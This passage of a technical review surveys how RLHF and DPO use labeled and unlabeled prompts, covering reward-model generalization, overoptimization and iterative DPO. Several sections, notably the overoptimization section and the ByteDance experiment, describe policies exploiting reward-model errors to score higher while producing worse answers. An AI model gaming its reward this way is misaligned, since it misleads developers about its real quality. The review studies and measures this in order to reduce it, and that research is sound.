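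This is consistent with the tie Lin and colleagues found on held-out pairs, since their training sets were much larger. It also agrees with the theoretical result that an explicit model can need fewer labels when the reward depends on few features. But the 2,000 evaluation pairs for each label came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the experiment tests learning from few labels, not accuracy on unfamiliar prompts.

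One weakness of Shi and colleagues' comparison is that they used the same learning rate for both methods and say they didn't tune it extensively. In one case, they also trained the reward model for twice as many epochs to raise its training accuracy. Lin and colleagues tuned each method separately and chose a learning rate five times higher for the explicit model. If GPT-2-large also needs different settings for the two methods, part of the gap at small sample sizes could come from the shared learning rate.

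### Why the implicit reward may transfer worse

DPO's harder target may also hurt it on new prompts, because the right probability of each token depends on everything that could follow it, which in turn depends on the reference policy. In Shi and colleagues' formula, the value of a token is $\beta\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{r/\beta}$, where the average is over the ways the reference policy might finish the response. DPO has to raise or lower the token's probability in line with that value.

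Suppose an answer can open with "The president is" and finish with a name, where the right name has reward 2 and a wrong one has reward 0. Let $\beta=1$, and treat the opening as one token. If the reference policy gives the right name for South Africa 40% of the time, the opening has a value of $\log(0.4e^2+0.6)=1.27$. The value is 1.91 for Brazil if the policy is right 90% of the time, and 0.28 for a small country where it is right 5% of the time.

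The reward follows one rule on all three prompts, so an explicit reward model that has learned the rule can apply it to any prompt. The policy has to raise the same opening by a different amount on each prompt, depending on what the reference model knows. Labels on the South African question teach the policy 1.27, which is the wrong amount for the other two prompts. This is a plausible reason for worse transfer, but neither group tests whether it explains Lin and colleagues' results. Shi and colleagues derive the formula to explain why DPO needs more labels.

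If the harder target is the cause, a larger model should handle it better. The explicit model's lead on shifted pairs does shrink from 3.7 points for Gemma-2B to 1.4 for Gemma-7B. But it is 3.2 points for Mistral-7B, which is about the same size, so size alone doesn't explain the pattern.

### Reward models that barely use the prompt

An explicit reward model can also fail on new prompts. Most responses in a preference dataset appear only once, so a model can fit the labels by learning what good responses look like in general, without learning whether they answer the prompt. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tested this with QRM-Llama3-8B, a published reward model. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets, replaced each prompt with randomly chosen other prompts, and recomputed the gap between the two responses'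 rewards. The new gaps stayed centered on the original values.

In the South Africa example from the first section, Ramaphosa is the right answer to "Who is the president?", but Zuma is the right answer to "Who was president in 2015?". A reward model that favors the longer answer with the polite caveat picks GPT-4's answer, Ramaphosa, for both questions. It makes no errors in training because the dataset contains only the first question.

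Mao and colleagues split the reward gap between two responses into a part that doesn't depend on the prompt, $\Delta r_2$, and the remainder, $\Delta r_1$. They define the prompt-free part as the shift that leaves the model undecided on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\mid y_1,y_2}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big]=\tfrac12.$$

The left side decreases steadily as $\Delta r_2$ grows, so a binary search finds the solution. The average is over prompts that could have produced these two responses. If the two questions about South Africa are equally likely and a reward model scores GPT-4's answer 2 points higher on both, then $\Delta r_2=2$ and none of the gap depends on the prompt. A good reward model would have gaps of 2 and $-2$, so $\Delta r_2=0$.

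Their training method favors pairs with a small prompt-free gap. At each step it computes this gap, $\Delta r_2$, for a batch, trains on the pairs below a moving threshold, and puts the others back for later. They tested it on a version of the preference dataset SHP in which the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. A 1-billion-parameter LLaMA model averaged 50.6% on RewardBench after ordinary training and 55.8% after training with their method.

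In a second test, they copied pairs, added an instruction to the prompt to answer as briefly or at as much length as possible, and reversed the label to match, so that the right choice depended on the prompt. Ordinary training on the mixture scored 46.4%, while their method scored 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from the original pairs alone. On the ordinary SHP data, their method raised the average from 63% to 72% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 55% to 64% for Mistral-7B.

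The swapped-prompt test probably overstates the problem for policy training. With a random prompt, both responses are usually off topic, but a policy rarely produces off-topic answers. On an unlabeled prompt, the reward model has to tell a good answer from a bad one when both fit the question. The improvement on RewardBench is better evidence that relying too much on the response also hurts accuracy in that case.

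### Pretraining the reward model on unlabeled responses

In Li and colleagues' error bound, unlabeled prompts reduce the prompt-sampling error but not the reward error. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) found a way to reduce the reward error with unlabeled data.

GRAM is a generative reward model. It takes a prompt with two responses and predicts the token "A" or "B" for the better one, whereas an ordinary reward model scores each response separately. To score a single response, GRAM compares it with a reference response in both orders and averages the two probabilities. In training, the model first learns to generate a pair of responses to each prompt, without preference labels. It then learns to predict the labels, with label smoothing that sets the target probability of the right label to 90% instead of 100%.

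Wang and colleagues took 400,000 pairs from a preference collection called Unified-Feedback and hid the labels during the first stage. Starting from LLaMA-3.1-8B, they got these accuracies:

| Training method | Held-out pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 69.3 | 74.1 |
| Generative, labels only | 66.8 | 80.0 |
| Generative with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 |

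GRAM gains 11 points on RewardBench, of which the generative format alone accounts for 6 and the unlabeled stage about 4. The ordinary model beats the generative one on held-out data but loses to it by 6 points on RewardBench, so the held-out results alone would have been misleading.

These unlabeled pairs come from the same collection as the labeled ones, so the table doesn't show whether unlabeled data from elsewhere would help. A summarization test addresses this more directly. With 5,000 labeled pairs, accuracy was 56.5% without pretraining, 67.4% after pretraining on 100,000 unlabeled pairs that contained no summaries, 71.6% after pretraining on a general mixture, and 74.7% after pretraining on unlabeled summaries alone. The unlabeled data helped even when they were about something else, but they helped more when they matched the prompts the reward model would score.

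Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the full GRAM model on 3,000 labeled summarization pairs. It reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a reward model trained on all 92,000 pairs. At \$1.30 each, the other 89,000 labels would cost about \$116,000, though GRAM's earlier training had also used general preference labels.

### Accuracy by kind of prompt

RewardBench reports each category separately, and the averages above hide large differences between them. The table shows accuracy by category, in percent, for explicit reward models from all three groups. The base models and training data differ between groups, so only rows from the same group are comparable.

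| Source | Training | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues (Gemma-2B) | Ordinary | 95.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 69.4 |
| Mao and colleagues (LLaMA-3-8B) | Ordinary | 91 | 39 | 46 | 75 | 63 |
| Mao and colleagues (LLaMA-3-8B) | Small prompt-free gaps first | 95 | 46 | 61 | 88 | 72 |
| Wang and colleagues (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | Ordinary | 80.7 | 73.5 | 74.9 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
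| Wang and colleagues (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | GRAM | 90.4 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 78.3 | 85.1 |

The ordinary model in the second row averages 63% accuracy, but it scores the worse answer higher on 61% of the hard chat pairs. If the policy-training pool included hard chat prompts, this reward model would mostly train the policy toward worse answers on them. Mao and colleagues' method improves the model's accuracy on the hard chat pairs, but it remains below 50%.

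With a few hundred labeled pairs for each kind of prompt, a developer could measure the reward model's accuracy by category and score unlabeled prompts only in the categories where the model is reliable.

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when the learned reward keeps rising during policy training while true quality falls. This happens partly because training favors responses whose reward is overestimated. Let the learned reward be $r_\phi=r^*+e$, where $r^*$ is the true reward and $e$ is the error. Suppose that over the reference policy's responses to a prompt, $r^*$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed with variances $v^2$ and $s^2$. The best policy reweights responses by $\exp((r^*+e)/\beta)$, which raises the average true reward by $v^2/\beta$ and the average error by $s^2/\beta$. With $v=1$, $s=0.5$ and $\beta=0.5$, the learned reward rises by 2.5, but the true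 reward rises by only 2.

In this case the learned reward exaggerates the gain, but true quality never falls, however small $\beta$ is. Quality falls only if the errors are worse on unusual responses, as with the rare bad type from earlier. With $\beta=2$, bad responses make up 11% of the policy's output, but with $\beta=0.5$ they make up more than 99%. If the other responses differ in true quality, mild optimization improves the policy, but stronger optimization makes it much worse.

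Researchers usually study overoptimization with a powerful "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a smaller proxy model learns from them, and the policy trains against the proxy. The best-known study of this kind, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2023), found that larger reward models and more preference data reduce overoptimization, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

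Wang and colleagues followed that study's method for best-of-$k$ sampling, which generates $k$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the original policy, $\log k-(k-1)/k$, measures the strength of this selection. For the ordinary reward models in their comparison, quality, as judged by a separate reward model, began to fall at a divergence of about 3, or roughly 54 responses per prompt. GRAM mostly avoided this decline up to 244 responses, the most they tried.

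To find where the proxy makes errors, Dai and colleagues collected the responses that a policy produced during RLHF. They counted a response as familiar if every token was one that the preference data could plausibly contain in that position. They then paired each response with one from the initial model and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with a familiar response, about the same as on the proxy's test set, but on only 58.1% of pairs with an unfamiliar one. The share of unfamiliar responses grew during training, so the test-set accuracy applied to a shrinking share of the policy's responses.

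Their remedy assigns the lowest possible value to unfamiliar tokens during training and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. They argue that this is more precise than the usual KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference even where the reward model is reliable. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that responses GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lie far from ordinary responses in the reward model's internal representation. Computing that distance takes no human labels, so developers could also monitor it on unlabeled prompts as a warning sign.

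Dai and colleagues sort responses, not prompts, so their figures don't show whether unfamiliar prompts make overoptimization worse. That probably depends on whether the reward model makes the same mistake on many prompts. In the two-prompt example, the policy had one parameter, and its best value was the average of the learned reward gaps. Suppose each learned gap is off by a shared error of 0.5 plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the independent errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 over 100 prompts and 0.01 over 10,000, but the shared error stays at 0.5.

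A preference for long answers is an error shared across prompts, and so is most of what Mao and colleagues call the prompt-free reward. Extra prompts don't average out such an error, and training on them gives the policy more practice at exploiting it. Mistakes about particular facts are closer to independent across prompts. A policy that has to behave similarly across prompts can't exploit each of these mistakes separately, but one flexible enough to treat every prompt differently would learn them too. Repeating Dai and colleagues' measurement separately on labeled and unlabeled prompts, with the same gold model, would show which kind of error dominates.

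## Language-model experiments that vary the policy-training prompts

Reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar prompts, so training a policy on such prompts could help or hurt the policy. Few groups have tested this on language models with the reward model held fixed, and most of them changed more than one property of the prompts at a time, such as their number, variety, or similarity to the test questions. In the theory, a larger set of prompts reduces the prompt-sampling error, while the other two properties change the shares $q_x$ that different kinds of prompt have in the training objective.

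### Prompts that resemble the test

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the most thorough comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2, and changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and the policy-training prompts in turn. They scored each model on 11 benchmarks in six categories, such as reasoning, coding and safety, and averaged over the categories.

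They trained four reward models, one for each combination of two sizes (13 and 70 billion parameters) and two sets of preference pairs. The smaller set was UltraFeedback, with 60,908 pairs, and the larger was a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and five other datasets.

The first prompt experiment targeted GSM, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with each reward model on prompts from three sources, using nominally 20,000 prompts each time. The first source was GSM's own training questions, and the second was a random sample of UltraFeedback prompts. For the third, they used a 70-billion-parameter model to label the topics of prompts from UltraFeedback and two collections of real chats, then kept only the math prompts and discarded their answers.

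Tülu 2 solved 46% of the GSM test problems before preference training and 62% after the best PPO run, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the GSM training questions. Both large reward models produced significant gains with these questions. The small UltraFeedback reward model did worse with either kind of math prompt than with the UltraFeedback prompts it had labels for. The small mixture model and the large UltraFeedback model did poorly with the general math prompts, which were relevant to the test but unfamiliar to the reward model.

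The same unlabeled questions helped or hurt depending on the reward model, as one would expect if reward error determines how much extra prompts help. The 16-point gain comes from prompts that are about as similar to the test questions as possible. GSM's training questions also come with correct answers, so a developer could check the policy's answers directly and skip the reward model.

The number of training steps complicates the comparison. Ivison and colleagues went through each prompt set once, with 64 prompts per step, so 20,000 prompts gave about 310 steps. They report that PPO needed about 900 steps to converge. GSM's training set has only about 7,500 questions, so the run on those questions either repeated them or was even shorter. It still beat every run on the full UltraFeedback set, the best of which scored 58% on GSM. For a narrow test, then, the prompts' relevance more than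 made up for their smaller number.

### A broader mix with no overall gain

In the second experiment, Ivison and colleagues tested whether new prompts improve a general assistant. They added 20,000 math prompts and 20,000 coding prompts to the 60,908 UltraFeedback prompts, then drew 60,908 at random from the combined pool. About 60% of the draw came from the original set and about 20% each from math and coding. Because the number of prompts stayed the same, this experiment measures the effect of changing the mix.

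Before preference training, the model scored 46.0 on GSM, 45.1 on coding and 56.8 on average. These are the scores after PPO:

| Reward model | GSM, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM, mixed prompts | Coding, UltraFeedback prompts | Coding, mixed prompts | Average, UltraFeedback prompts | Average, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0 | 54.5 | 47.7 | 47.8 | 62.2 | 61.9 |
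| 13B, mixture | 51.0 | 50.5 | 46.8 | 43.8 | 61.6 | 60.9 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0 | 56.5 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 62.8 | 62.4 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5 | 52.0 | 46.1 | 44.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The mixed prompts lowered the overall average with every reward model, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. GSM scores rose with two reward models and fell with the other two, for an average change of zero. Coding scores improved slightly with two reward models and fell by 3.0 and 1.2 points with the other two. Ivison and colleagues suggest that UltraFeedback was already varied enough, so shifting the mix toward math and code reduced training on everything else.

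The table also shows that RewardBench accuracy poorly predicts the quality of the resulting policy. The 13-billion-parameter mixture model has the highest RewardBench accuracy, 79.8%, compared with 61.0% for the model of the same size trained only on UltraFeedback. Yet the policies trained against the mixture model were worse on both sets of prompts.

To test the effect of the number of prompts, Ivison and colleagues also trained on the whole combined pool of about 100,000 prompts instead of cutting it down to 61,000. With the same labels and reward models, this brought no further improvement. PPO on the original set took three days, and generating responses took more than 95% of its running time, so the extra 40,000 prompts would have added about two days. However, the added prompts were all about math and code, so this run changed the mix as well as the number.

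The result with Llama 3 8B, a newer base model, is much worse. With the large UltraFeedback reward model and the UltraFeedback prompts, PPO raised the average score from 61.3 to 65.8. With the mixed prompts, the average dropped to 58.9, lower than before preference training, and reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6. Ivison and colleagues say only that the mixed prompts did not improve performance. Such a large drop in a single configuration may come from a failed training run, since they occasionally saw PPO collapse in other settings, but it is a reminder that unlabeled prompts can do harm.

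They conclude that preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model, and finally the policy-training prompts. In their best models, DPO on the best dataset raised the average from 56.8 to 61.0. Switching to PPO raised it to 62.2, and the larger reward model raised it to 62.8, but the mixed prompts lowered it to 62.4. The ranking applies to a general assistant, but on GSM, the larger reward model added 5 points and switching to GSM's training questions added about 4 more.

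In the step from DPO to PPO, both methods used the same labeled data, and PPO trained on the prompts from that data. PPO scored 1.2 points higher on UltraFeedback and 0.7 points higher on average over five datasets. Unlabeled prompts can't have caused this advantage, so it must come from the fresh responses, the separate reward model or the algorithm itself.

### Three times as many logic problems

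A study of logical reasoning comes closer to varying only the number of prompts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF*, built a program called MuseD that writes logic problems. The program starts from a conclusion such as "All ALPHA are BETA" and splits it into two premises that imply it, "All ALPHA are GAMMA" and "All GAMMA are BETA". It can then split the premises in the same way, so a five-step problem comes from five splits. The terms are Greek letters or invented words, so a model can't answer from general knowledge.

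The program also scores the answers. GAMMA in the example is a middle term, which a correct argument has to eliminate. The step score is the share of middle terms that an answer eliminates, and a separate score records whether the answer reaches the right conclusion. Li, Zhang and colleagues used these scores to build 15,000 preference pairs from 6,587 logic problems, and trained a reward model on them together with about 270,000 UltraFeedback pairs.

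They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with PPO on the UltraFeedback prompts plus different sets of logic problems. All scores are percentages. The first row shows a policy trained without logic problems, using a reward model trained without logic pairs.

| Logic problems in policy training | Step score | Correct conclusions | Average on five other logic benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 57.3 | 41.1 |
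| 6,587 with labels | 43.8 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
| 6,587 drawn from a pool of 20,000 | 43.1 | 67.6 | 47.8 |
| 20,000 | 49.9 | 75.9 | 42.3 |

Expanding the policy-training set from 6,587 to 20,000 problems raised both MuseD scores by about 6 points with the same labels and reward model. This is the clearest gain from additional unlabeled prompts among the experiments here. The conditions were ideal because one program generated the labeled, unlabeled and test problems, so the reward model never had to score an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

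The same expansion lowered scores on the five other benchmarks by almost 7 points, erasing most of the gain from the logic training. On ProntoQA, which has problems much like MuseD's, accuracy fell from 86.8% to 67.2%. Li, Zhang and colleagues blame overfitting, since logic problems from one program now made up a larger share of training. This is similar to the two-prompt example from the theory, where adding more of one prompt pulled the policy toward that prompt and away from the other. The larger set also meant more training steps, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the new problems.

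The third row tests whether fresh prompts are better than the same number of labeled ones, which the neural bandit simulation did not test. The rate of correct conclusions was 2.2 points lower with the replacement problems, but this could be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points with 2,000 test problems. Li, Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model scores answers more accurately on problems it has seen. The test is also weakened by overlap between the two sets. The pool of 20,000 includes the original 6,587, so a random draw would take about a third of the replacements from the labeled set. Still, the result makes a large benefit from fresh prompts alone unlikely in this setting.

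MuseD's labels cost almost nothing, because the program can score any answer. A developer who wanted to train on 20,000 logic problems could generate labels for all of them, or use the program's score as the reward. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a reward model can apply what it learned to new prompts of the same kind, but it provides little evidence about whether doing so saves money.

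### From one million prompts to six million

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran a far larger test at ByteDance. Their usual PPO training used one million prompts. They collected five million more, mostly from open sources, that covered math, coding, instruction following and creative writing. They then trained a model of about 25 billion parameters on all six million.

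The overall test score was 37.7 with both one million and six million prompts. Scores on coding, math and science, logic, and knowledge each rose by less than a point, while the score on out-of-distribution questions fell by 1.5. Performance peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

This may be partly because the model never saw many of the new prompts. Shen and colleagues compare the best versions of their models from the first 4,000 steps, and covering all six million prompts in that time would require 1,500 per step. But they found a more direct cause in the rewards.

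Shen and colleagues use a reward system that compares the policy's response with a reference answer and outputs a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means equally good. For reasoning tasks, the reference is a known correct answer. For other tasks, it is the best of several responses that the model gave before PPO, as chosen by an ordinary reward model. On about 90% of the new prompts, the policy's response scored above 0.5, meaning that the reward system rated it better than the reference. When the researchers read the responses, they found many that were worse than the reference but contained patterns that raised the score. This problem was more common and more severe at higher scores.

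They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores within each type of task and added these to the original million. This raised the score of a model with about 150 billion parameters on a harder test from 34.0 to 35.1. On the smaller model, scores kept rising between steps 2,000 and 4,000, whereas they levelled off with the original prompts alone. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts gave noticeably worse results than keeping 10%.

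This filter needs no human labels, which makes it more practical than measuring the reward model's accuracy on every kind of prompt. But a low score may mean either that the reward model is harder to exploit on that prompt or that the policy is bad at it and has more to learn. Shen and colleagues offer both explanations, and the experiment can't distinguish them.

The quality of the reward also affected how long training kept helping. On tasks where a program checked the answers, for example by running code, test scores rose throughout. On tasks where the reward model could compare answers with a known correct one, they rose for about 2,800 steps. With the other references, or with an ordinary reward model, they rose for about 2,100 steps and then fell. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) similarly reports that more prompts bring little improvement in traditional RLHF, but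 that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained on answers a program can check, kept improving on a large curated dataset. Li, Xu and Yu's error bound likewise implies that extra prompts can remove only the part of the gap that reward error doesn't cause.

### Variety, and how few prompts may be enough

The survey's claim about traditional RLHF comes from *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024). They trained mainly with GLM4-9B, a Chinese open model, and found that it improved quickly at the start of policy training. After that, more data brought only marginal gains, even though the learned reward kept rising. They recommend collecting as many diverse prompts as possible for the reward model, but only a moderate number of high-quality prompts for the policy.

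That finding tracks training over time, so the number of prompts and the number of training steps increase together. Hou and colleagues also varied how many responses the policy generates for each prompt, since two-stage RLHF can also produce extra responses without new human labels. Here too, the gains shrank quickly. Going from one response to four helped on most tasks, but going to eight or sixteen added less. On AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, sixteen responses did significantly worse than fewer.

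A few thousand prompts can be enough for a large improvement. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a published reward model on only 7,500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. They mainly studied models that write out their reasoning first, but they also trained versions that answer directly, as in ordinary RLHF. The direct version's average score on three chat benchmarks rose from 7.1 after supervised fine-tuning to 32.1 after reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained with a much longer process and millions of examples, scored 10.1.

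Bhaskar and colleagues report that prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, work better for chat than alternatives such as UltraChat, a collection of synthetic ones. They credit the variety and difficulty of real requests. But one of their three benchmarks, WildBench, also takes its questions from WildChat, so some of the advantage may come from the prompts' resemblance to the test. The comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of variety.

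Ivison and colleagues offer some evidence on prompt variety, though from DPO on labeled pairs. They split UltraFeedback by prompt source and trained a separate model on each part. Each source gave the best result in at least one benchmark category, and they conclude that a diverse set of prompts is important. The average scores give less support for that conclusion. About 10,000 pairs from a single source gave an average of 58.1 or 58.6, depending on the source. Three sets of 10,000 pairs, grouped by the strength of the models that wrote the answers rather than by prompt source, gave between 57.3 and 58.1. All 60,908 pairs gave 61.0. The single-source sets did at least as well as the other sets of similar size, which suggests that the full dataset is better mainly because it is larger. The comparison is rough because the sets also differ in which models wrote the responses.

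### What nobody has measured

None of these language-model experiments matches the bandit table, which raises the number of unlabeled prompts from $2n$ to $10n$ and keeps everything else the same. MuseD comes closest, with two prompt-set sizes from one source. ByteDance's experiment covers a wider range, but the added prompts had a different mix from the originals. Both used only one set of labels, so they don't show how the value of extra prompts changes as $n$ grows. The same is true of Swamy and colleagues' summarization test, in which nearly tripling the training data with unlabeled prompts barely helped.

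A clean experiment would draw every policy-training set at random from one large pool and use the same reward model and number of steps for each, so that small sets repeat prompts where large sets supply new ones. Repeating the experiment with reward models trained on 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 labeled pairs would show whether a better reward model lets the policy benefit from more prompts. Ivison and colleagues ran half of this comparison. When they repeated the UltraFeedback prompts three times, scores on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares chat responses, kept rising, but GSM scores rose and then fell. They didn't run the same number of steps on fresh prompts, so it's unclear whether the drop in GSM scores came from repetition or from overoptimization.

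Another problem is that the 2024 experiments used models much weaker than today's, mostly with 8 to 13 billion parameters. Ivison and colleagues based their main results on Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Better reward models should make more unlabeled prompts usable, but a better policy may need fewer of them and may also find the reward model's mistakes sooner.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) gives some evidence for the last possibility. It fixes the reward model, varies the size of the policy from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and measures quality with a separate reference model. With a reward model that reasons before it judges, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked higher but earlier, at about step 130. A policy that peaks at step 130 gains nothing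 from later prompts. With a reward model that gives its verdict directly, larger policies simply scored higher, and the paper cautions that the early peaks don't establish a mechanism. In Hou and colleagues' tests, which went up to 200 billion parameters, larger policies also gained less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same size. More encouragingly, ByteDance's combined method, which trains on math and coding first and filters the new prompts, raised the scores of both the 25- and 150-billion-parameter models by 1.1 points on its main test.

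## Direct preference methods trained on reward-model labels

Most of the experiments on extra prompts trained the policy with PPO. *WildReward* showed that DPO can also train on unlabeled prompts if a reward model picks the better response. This gives DPO the main data advantage of two-stage RLHF without reinforcement learning.

### From unlabeled prompts to labeled pairs

Lin and colleagues write out the procedure as an algorithm. It starts with a preference dataset and a separate list of prompts.

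1. Fit a reward model to the labeled pairs, and train a first policy on the same pairs with DPO.
2. Sample several responses to each prompt on the list from the current policy. Lin and colleagues use eight.
3. Score each response with the reward model.
4. Pair the highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring response, as the rejected one.
5. Train the policy on these pairs with the DPO loss, and go back to step 2 with the new policy.

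Researchers call this iterative or online DPO. According to *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), each round usually takes a new share of the prompts, so with three rounds, each uses a third. In its experiments, iterative DPO consistently beat ordinary DPO, but it required generating and scoring new responses in every round. The usual reason for repeating the loop, given in *RLHF Workflow* (2024), is that new pairs cover responses the original dataset missed.

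The procedure doesn't fit neatly into either family of methods:

| Method | Judge of the training pairs | Can use unlabeled prompts | Fresh responses | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | People | No | No | No |
| DPO on reward-model labels | Reward model | Yes | Yes | No |
| DPO on its own labels | The policy's implicit reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-stage RLHF | Reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

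The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) concludes that iterative DPO is best understood as an on-policy method, even though it takes its loss from offline DPO.

Replacing PPO with DPO loses some information. The reward model scores each response, but the DPO loss uses only which one scored higher. *REBEL* (2024) identifies this as the main difference between iterative DPO and its own method, which fits the policy to the gap between the scores.

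In the two-prompt example from the theory, including the unlabeled prompt B in the RLHF policy step raised the value from 0.11 to 0.281, and DPO with human labels at both prompts reached 0.276. DPO also reaches 0.276 if the reward model labels the pairs, with each label drawn at random using the predicted win probability. But if the higher-scoring response is always labeled the winner, response 1 always wins at A and always loses at B. The policy has to use the same probabilities at both prompts, so it chooses each response half the time, and its value falls to 0.25. *Beyond RLHF* proposes a method that avoids this drop by training the policy to match the reward model's estimated preferences instead of a single winner.

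Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of several responses makes a small error in the reward model less likely to reverse the label, because the gap between their scores is larger. If scores follow a normal distribution, the gap averages 2.8 standard deviations for such a pair chosen from eight responses, compared with 1.1 for two random responses. However, the highest-scored of eight is also more likely to be a response that the reward model overrates.

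Repeating the loop also weakens the KL penalty if each round takes the previous policy as its reference, as REBEL's implementation of iterative DPO does. With win probabilities as labels and exact optimization, each round multiplies the policy by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $T$ rounds

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

A single round with a penalty of $\beta/T$ would give the same policy. For the South African question with $\beta=1$, a second round raises the share of "Ramaphosa" from 83% to 97%. If the reward model prefers a wrong answer, a second round raises that answer's share in the same way.

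### Splitting a labeling budget between a judge and a policy

The loop above collects all its human labels at the start. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024), short for discriminator-guided DPO, instead spreads them over training. It has a fixed budget of "gold" labels, which come from people or a substitute for them. It also trains on "silver" labels, which come from the reward model and require only computation.

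At each step, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, the reward model picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step on the pair. At regular intervals, the method selects a few recent pairs, by default those with the smallest gap in reward, and gets gold labels for them. Both the reward model and the policy train on these gold labels. The reward model never trains on its own (silver) labels, so it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.

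Singhal and colleagues tested this on four tasks whose reward functions they wrote themselves. In Word Collector, a response of 50 tokens earns a point for each of 30 common words it contains. In Unique Nouns, it earns a point for each different noun. Contrastive Distillation rewards text to which a larger language model assigns high probability and a smaller one assigns low probability. In Math Expressions, the policy writes a step-by-step calculation and loses points for each character that differs from the correct calculation. The policies were OPT models from Meta with 125 million parameters, or 1.3 billion for Math Expressions.

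| | Unique Nouns | Word Collector | Contrastive Distillation | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels before training | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Gold labels during training | 1,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Silver labels | 16,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |

The experiments compared D2PO with three kinds of baseline, each using the same total number of gold labels. The first was ordinary DPO on a fixed set of gold labels. The second used a fixed reward model to train the policy on fresh responses, with either PPO or the DPO loss. The third collected gold labels throughout training, as D2PO does, but trained the policy only on those labels, without a reward model.

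Both methods that collected labels during training did much better than those that collected them all in advance. D2PO also beat the gold-only baseline on three tasks. It reached a higher reward on Word Collector and Contrastive Distillation, and reached the maximum reward sooner on Unique Nouns. There was no clear difference on math. Singhal and colleagues write that D2PO reached a reward of about 35 on Word Collector with 100 labels, while the gold-only baseline needed 300. The maximum reward on Word Collector is 30, so they probably meant Unique Nouns.

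The gold-only baseline makes fewer policy updates than D2PO, so Singhal and colleagues also tested it with several passes over each batch. On Word Collector, with 4,000 labels, its reward rose from 12.1 with one pass to 16.2 with four, but fell to 2.1 with sixteen, when it made as many updates as D2PO. The policy can learn only a limited amount from the same pairs, and adding new pairs lets training continue even if their labels are somewhat noisy.

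Unlabeled data is useful here only because the reward model stays accurate. A reward model trained once, on 50,000 gold labels, became less accurate on the policy's responses as the policy changed, and at some points did no better than chance. D2PO's reward model had far fewer labels, but some of them were recent, and it didn't degrade. In a small side experiment, five new labeled pairs raised a reward model's accuracy on Contrastive Distillation from 43% to 57%, while a DPO model of the same kind stayed at 44%. Singhal and colleagues call this initial evidence, and each test set had only 250 pairs.

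A more realistic experiment used Llama 2 7B on UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4 providing 500 gold labels during training at a cost of \$60 per run. D2PO beat the baselines on the GPT-4 scores, but the results on AlpacaEval 2, where win rates ranged from 6% to 10%, showed no consistent pattern. So the evidence that D2PO needs fewer labels comes mainly from small models and artificial rewards.

D2PO doesn't isolate the effect of unlabeled prompts. Its silver pairs contain both fresh responses and prompts without gold labels, and no experiment varies only the number of prompts.

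### Pseudo-labels without a separate reward model

Several recent methods drop the reward model and let the policy label its own responses. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) first trains Mistral 7B with DPO on 2,000 labeled pairs from UltraFeedback. Three further rounds use 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new unlabeled prompts. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, and the one with the higher implicit reward becomes the preferred response. When a label looks doubtful, the method softens the target so that the policy doesn't learn it with full confidence.

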